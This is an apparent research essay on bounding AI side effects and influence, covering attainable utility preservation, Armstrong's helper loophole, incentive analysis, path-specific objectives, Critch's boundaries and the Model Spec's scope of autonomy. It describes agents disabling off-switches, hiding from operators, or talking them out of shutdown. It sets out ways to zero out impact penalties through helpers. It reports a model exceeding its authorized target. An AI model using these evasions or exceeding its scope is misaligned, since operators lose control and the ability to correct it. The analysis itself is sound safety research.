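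Later work suggests that this test was unusually hard. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 21 models and found that they did better when choosing between two texts than when judging one alone. Much of this success came from models' tendency to claim whichever text they thought was better, so they did very well against weaker models and fell below chance against stronger ones. Quality did not explain all of the results, however. When the paper estimated how each model would do against an opponent with an equal public rating, 21 of 23 came out above chance in the easiest format, 17 of them clearly. Training models to recognize their own text also made them prefer it, which would be a problem if a copy of the coding agent's model reviewed its code.

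Lindsey's experiments give some evidence that models use more than style. He forced Claude Opus 4.1 to answer a question with an irrelevant word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. It normally said the word was an accident. When he added the pattern for bread to its calculations before the forced answer, it tended to accept the word as intended and invent a reason for it. Adding the pattern afterwards had no such effect. So the model seems to check what it says against a trace of what it was about to say, and someone who can alter the trace can make it accept words it didn't choose.

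### What each account asks of a self-model

If an agent's boundary is a Markov blanket, its self-model must represent which variables carry information into the agent and which carry it out. Otherwise the agent can't distinguish an observation from interference. The open models in Singh and colleagues' experiment mostly failed to make this distinction.

Under the causal account, the agent would have to represent its own policy as a mechanism variable, which means knowing how its behavior would change if its actions had different effects. None of these experiments measured that. To test it, an experimenter would have to ask a model how often it would give in to users if giving in were penalized, not just how often it does now, and then introduce the penalty and check the model's answer against its behavior.

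An extended-mind theorist would say that a coding agent's self-model should cover its notes as well as its weights, if the agent relies on those notes. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system could describe itself accurately without introspection by looking up a record of its own behavior. If that record were in the agent's notes file, Clark could count reading it as remembering. Rupert could answer that the agent is only reading about itself, as anyone else might. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, an outside model that read such records predicted the recorded models' behavior better than those models did themselves, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19.

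A bridge rule requires the agent to know precisely which physical events produce its observations and which carry out its actions, but the agent doesn't need to store its complete state. Kosoy and Appel's agent must also include its own source code in its self-model.

If the boundary between agent and environment is a choice of description, a self-model needs only whatever predicts the events of interest. A general picture of AI assistants may then be a good self-model, since it predicted the models' behavior about as well as their answers about themselves did. It would not help someone choose between two models, because its predictions are the same for both.

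## Specifying what an AI may influence

Suppose a company tells its coding agent not to affect the payments code. Someone has to decide whether "the payments code" means one folder, or also includes the settings file its programs read and the database they write to. Someone also has to decide which effects count as the agent's. The agent might leave a script running that later changes the folder. Or it might write in its notes that the payments code looks slow, and a colleague might read the note and rewrite the code. If the rule covers everything that follows from the agent's output, it covers both cases, along with anything people do after reading the agent's replies. If the rule is narrower, someone has to decide which of these effects to leave out.

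Any rule of the form "do not affect X" needs a boundary around the agent and another around X. It also needs a comparison with what would have happened without the agent's action, because X, such as a company's payments code, may change whatever the agent does.

### Attainable utility preservation

An *impact measure* is meant to avoid the need for a boundary around X. It penalizes an agent for changing its environment more than the task requires, without a list of things to protect. A much-discussed example is attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency* (2019). They observe that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and ruining a machine interferes with making anything the machine could produce. An action that greatly changes how well the agent could pursue many different goals has therefore probably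 had a large side effect.

The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, $R_1$ to $R_n$, to represent these other goals. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on pursued $R_i$ as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty compares this with what the agent could expect after doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

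$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R$ is the reward for the actual task, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, and the coding agent is considering deleting an old database to save space. It could still get 10 on the auxiliary goal if it does nothing, but only 4 if it deletes the database. The penalty of 6 is divided by 10 and multiplied by $\lambda$, so the agent loses $0.6\lambda$ from its reward. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, that is about 0.4.

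A rise from 10 to 16 would incur the same penalty, even though becoming more capable of other things seems to do no damage. The penalty covers gains because an agent about to be shut down could raise all its auxiliary values by hiding from its operators, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage that.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without side effects such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. As few as five random auxiliary reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect. The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, mattered more, because reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, which turned a reward of 1 into $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished the task. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a more complicated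 test, where a single auxiliary reward function worked well.

### What counts as doing nothing

Comparing the world with its state when the agent started penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing it with a world in which the agent had never acted avoids this, but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have destroyed it. The vase would have been broken if the robot had never acted, so the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

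Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step, a baseline they call *stepwise inaction*. Once the robot has rescued the vase, it receives no penalty for leaving the vase alone.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma = 0.996$, disabling the switch now is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actually shutting down would give 250. Turner and colleagues address this with a *rollout*, in which the agent predicts what would happen if it took each option and then did nothing for several steps, and compares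 the results.

The older comparison, against the starting state, has some merit. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports that the agent left the off-switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline, probably because disabling the switch was irreversible. It also warns that penalizing gains as well as losses makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes people want.

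AUP needs a boundary around the agent, though not around the vase, because its formula depends on what the agent could achieve and on what counts as the agent doing nothing. If a coding agent started a script an hour ago and has sent no commands since, the formula treats it as doing nothing, even if the script is still running.

### The helper that escapes the penalty

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, turned this into a general objection. In his simplest example, from the *Appendix* to a series of posts on the problem, a robot earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on. The designers don't want the robot to become that powerful, so they add one auxiliary reward, for standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by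 teleporting.

The robot starts two moves from a glowing square. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the red button is worth 1, the robot's auxiliary value is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ at that distance and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ one move closer. AUP works so far, because a heavy enough penalty keeps the robot exactly two moves away. It zigzags down the corridor and presses the blue button without gaining the power to teleport.

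But suppose the robot can build a helper from parts lying around. It stays two moves from a glowing square while it builds, so its own auxiliary value never changes and it incurs no penalty. When the helper is finished, the robot does nothing for ever, which by definition incurs no penalty either. The helper walks to the nearest glowing square, teleports to the blue button and earns the reward. This is worthwhile if walking down the corridor would take about three turns longer than building the helper. Armstrong adds that the helper can have the same objective as the robot, penalty included, because the penalty refers to the first robot's abilities, not the helper's.

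Whether the trick works depends on the baseline and on what the penalty measures. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a helper defeats every impact measure that uses stepwise inaction, even one that compares billions of facts about the world and doesn't depend on the agent's abilities. The agent does nothing, so the real world and the comparison world are identical, and both include whatever the helper has done. If the baseline is instead a world where the agent never acted, a measure of facts about the world still works, because it counts changes no matter who made them. A measure of the agent's abilities works less well. In the corridor, the helper would have to stay off the red button but could still learn to teleport.

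### Attempts at repair

Fixing this by adding the helper's abilities to the agent's would require a definition of a helper, which Armstrong thinks nobody can supply. The helper could be an unintelligent object, such as a boulder that the robot sets rolling towards the blue button, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it pursued the red button.

Under the causal account of agency, the robot and its helper would count as one adaptive system, like the thermostat and its designers, and a penalty could apply to both together. The boulder would then be inside the boundary too. This solves only part of the problem, because someone still has to calculate what the combined system could achieve, and that system keeps growing as the helper builds things of its own.

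A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed leaving out the definition and choosing the auxiliary rewards more carefully. One could reward, for example, any state other than the state before the helper existed. Using rollouts, the agent would foresee that the world keeps changing after it stops acting, so it would be penalized for building the helper. Armstrong replied that this penalty has to exceed the penalty for every useful plan without a helper, and that a clever helper can fine-tune its effects in a way that ordinary actions can't.

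Turner has suggested penalizing the agent for becoming better at its *own* task than it would be after doing nothing. An agent would build a helper only to do better at its task, so it would be penalized for the benefit it sought. Armstrong also found a way around this penalty. The agent programs the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if construction finishes on time, but not if it finishes a turn late. Working and pausing then lead to the same expected reward at every step, so the penalty is zero.

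*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks an agent's five objectives so that higher ones always take priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, limiting impact and, last, doing the task. Any helper the agent creates must inherit all five. Inheritance would not have stopped Armstrong's helper, which already had the robot's objective. It has a better chance of working here because Nayebi's penalty depends on features of the world, such as whether the off-switch works, rather than on what one particular agent could achieve. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can rewrite an agent, no general procedure can determine whether the result will ever misbehave, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

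*Be Considerate* (2021) has the agent consider how its actions affect other agents, which may prevent some harm to them. The designer then has to specify who the other agents are, and a helper would presumably be one of them.

### Removing the reason to interfere

Another approach is to accept that an AI will affect X but try to ensure that it has no reason to. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a reason as an *instrumental control incentive*. Suppose X responded as if the agent had chosen a different action, while everything else responded to the action it really chose. If this would change the reward of an agent already acting optimally, the agent has an incentive to control X. As with reward tampering, this incentive requires a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through X, to its reward.

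Ward and colleagues distinguish an agent's intention, which concerns its reasons for choosing its policy, from an incentive, which concerns what would benefit an optimal agent. If a system is too weak to discover that manipulation would benefit it, it would have the incentive to manipulate but not the intention.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. Its designers want it to show posts that suit each user's interests, not polarizing posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict. But the posts can affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions.

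The proposed redesign rewards the system for *predicted* clicks, using a model of the opinions the user held before seeing any recommendations. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that the system would then treat any change in opinion as irrelevant to its performance. Everitt and colleagues judged the design safe because no path in the new diagram leads through the user's later opinions to the reward.

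Kenton and colleagues found that this verdict depends on where the model of the user came from. In practice, a company would probably train it on records of past users' clicks. Suppose angry political posts made those users angrier, which led them to click more. A model trained on these records predicts more clicks for angry posts even when the present user is calm, so the recommender learns to show them. If the posts had put people off politics instead, the records would be different, and so would the model and the recommendations. On the causal account, the system's influence is therefore goal-directed, because its policy adapts to how people's opinions respond to it.

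The ordinary diagram is the same whichever way the company builds the model. The difference appears only in a diagram with mechanism variables, which shows that the rule for predicting clicks depends on the rule for how opinions change when the model is trained on its users' past reactions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis based on ordinary diagrams is reliable only when no rule, apart from the agents' own decision rules, depends on another. They say this assumption is often reasonable but fails for a model trained this way.

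### Path-specific objectives

Kenton and colleagues suspect that Everitt and colleagues had a different procedure in mind, one set out by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designers first single out the *delicate* parts of the world, those that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent then learns to maximize only the effect of its actions that does not pass through them. Its score for an action $a$ is, up to a constant,

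$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\; \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\; a}$$

This is the reward the agent would get from taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, if the delicate variables $\mathbf{Z}$ behaved as they would have after some default action $\bar a$. The designers can estimate that behavior by simulating a policy they trust, by assuming a typical rate of change, or by freezing the variables at their present values, as when they reward clicks predicted from the user's original opinions.

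Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, gets the reward of 10, and has no reason to help the person out.

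They also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever articles they saw, and more loyal to the service when they liked those articles. The simulation treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as something the recommender was allowed to influence. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random.

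Farquhar and colleagues rightly conclude from this that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variables are *stable*, meaning that accidental effects on them are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed the right way in the right places but survives use as a mallet. An example can show that a variable is unstable, but they know of no good way to prove that one is stable. A permitted incentive can also have the same effect as a forbidden one. If polarized users are more loyal, a recommender that is allowed to build loyalty has an incentive to favor polarizing posts.

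The method also doesn't fully remove the doubt about the user model. The designers have to know how clicks depend on opinions, separately from how opinions respond to posts. A simulation can establish this, but experiments generally can't without further assumptions, except for effects within a single step. Kenton and colleagues list Farquhar and colleagues' paper among those whose conclusions their example calls into question.

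Path-specific objectives rely more on drawing boundaries than impact measures do, because someone must decide which variables are delicate. In the simulation, that boundary separated a person's preferences from the same person's loyalty.

### Respecting boundaries

Andrew Critch would draw the line around the whole person. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he proposes that AI should respect the boundaries of living systems. His examples of boundaries include cell membranes, yard fences and national borders, so the proposal also covers households, countries and presumably companies.

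*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* gives the simplest form of the rule, defining a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket that bypasses the person's senses. An early version of the post hypothesized that most, if not all, active harm from AI would be a forceful violation of this kind, such as murder, which violates a physical boundary, or mind control, which violates an informational one. The post also reports that the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) hopes to use boundaries in his Open Agency Architecture, in which people would write safety requirements in mathematical form and check an AI's intended behavior against them before it acted. Boundaries suit this plan because people can state them in terms of cause and effect without first formalizing everything they value.

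A rule against all infiltration would wrongly forbid surgery. Critch addresses this with an example of two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its membrane. If Alex does this in a way that leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and Bailey's rule leads it to open its membrane too, then DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. A crossing violates a boundary unless it happens in accordance with the decision rule of the system inside. A surgeon with the patient's consent is in Alex's position. So is a contractor whom a company has let into its network, but not an intruder who reads the same files.

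Critch also speculates that respect for boundaries tends to emerge wherever many living systems have to get along, because very different parties can agree on the concepts of information and causation. He cites a human precedent, the Belmont Report, the American code of ethics for research on human subjects, under which a powerful institution should respect people's ability to decide for themselves.

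The rule seems to cover too little in one respect, because a person can be seriously harmed without anything crossing their boundary against their will. For example, an AI could buy all the flats in a town without damaging any resident's decision rule. AUP might penalise this, because owning the flats would change what the AI could do.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is a harder test for the boundary rule, because words come in through the eyes and ears. By Critch's measure, neither a lie, a sales pitch nor a geometry lesson causes any infiltration. A commenter on the formalizing post said that knowing an attacker can get in only through the front door doesn't help much. The commenter thought that if a superintelligence doesn't filter what it shows people for their safety, the only responsible course might be to take in nothing at all for a very long time.

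Critch's condition about decision rules does better than infiltration here. Keeping someone awake for three days and then asking for a signature interferes with the rule itself, even though all of the influence passes through the senses. But most persuasion leaves the rule working and changes what it concludes. Any useful decision rule responds to new information, so a changed conclusion can't be the sign of a violation. A defender could add that people's rules include views on how others may change their minds, and that most people would object to a method the persuader has to hide. This standard is sensible and close to informed consent in the Belmont Report's sense, but mutual information can't measure whether it is met.

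An impact penalty would apply to persuasion only when the persuasion changed what the AI could achieve, for example if the AI talked its operators out of shutting it down. Path-specific objectives seem the most useful of these tools against persuasion, because they give the AI no reward for changing someone's mind as a means to an end. They don't prevent persuasion that happens as a side effect, and they would be wrong for a tutor, whose job is to change what people believe.

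### Written limits for deployed models

Developers also set limits in ordinary language. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has required any model that works independently for long periods to have an agreed *scope of autonomy*. The scope states which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and up to what limit, and when the model has to stop and ask. Side effects include spending money, exposing private data and using security permissions. Every scope must include a shutdown timer that ends the work unless an authorized user renews it.

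The document relies on what the user and the model have agreed, which may be unspoken for a small task, rather than defining the boundary of the agent or of anything the agent might affect. It uses the user's expectations where the research proposals need a baseline. It says models should prefer actions that people can reverse, much as an impact measure would, but it doesn't score those actions numerically.

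The Model Spec explicitly requires a model to consider the side effects of any subagents it uses, and allows it to delegate only within its own scope. Armstrong's robot would break the delegation rule by building a helper with more freedom than the robot had, even though the robot's own abilities never changed. The Model Spec also prohibits models from steering users by manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts, so it covers some persuasion that the boundary rule misses.

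This approach depends on the model to interpret all this and recognize side effects, and training may not have made it inclined to do so. In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol still went beyond its authorized target long after OpenAI had published the rule about scope. For the payments code, the company can also withhold permission to write to the folder. That stops the agent and any script running under its account from changing the code, but it doesn't stop the colleague who reads the agent's notes.
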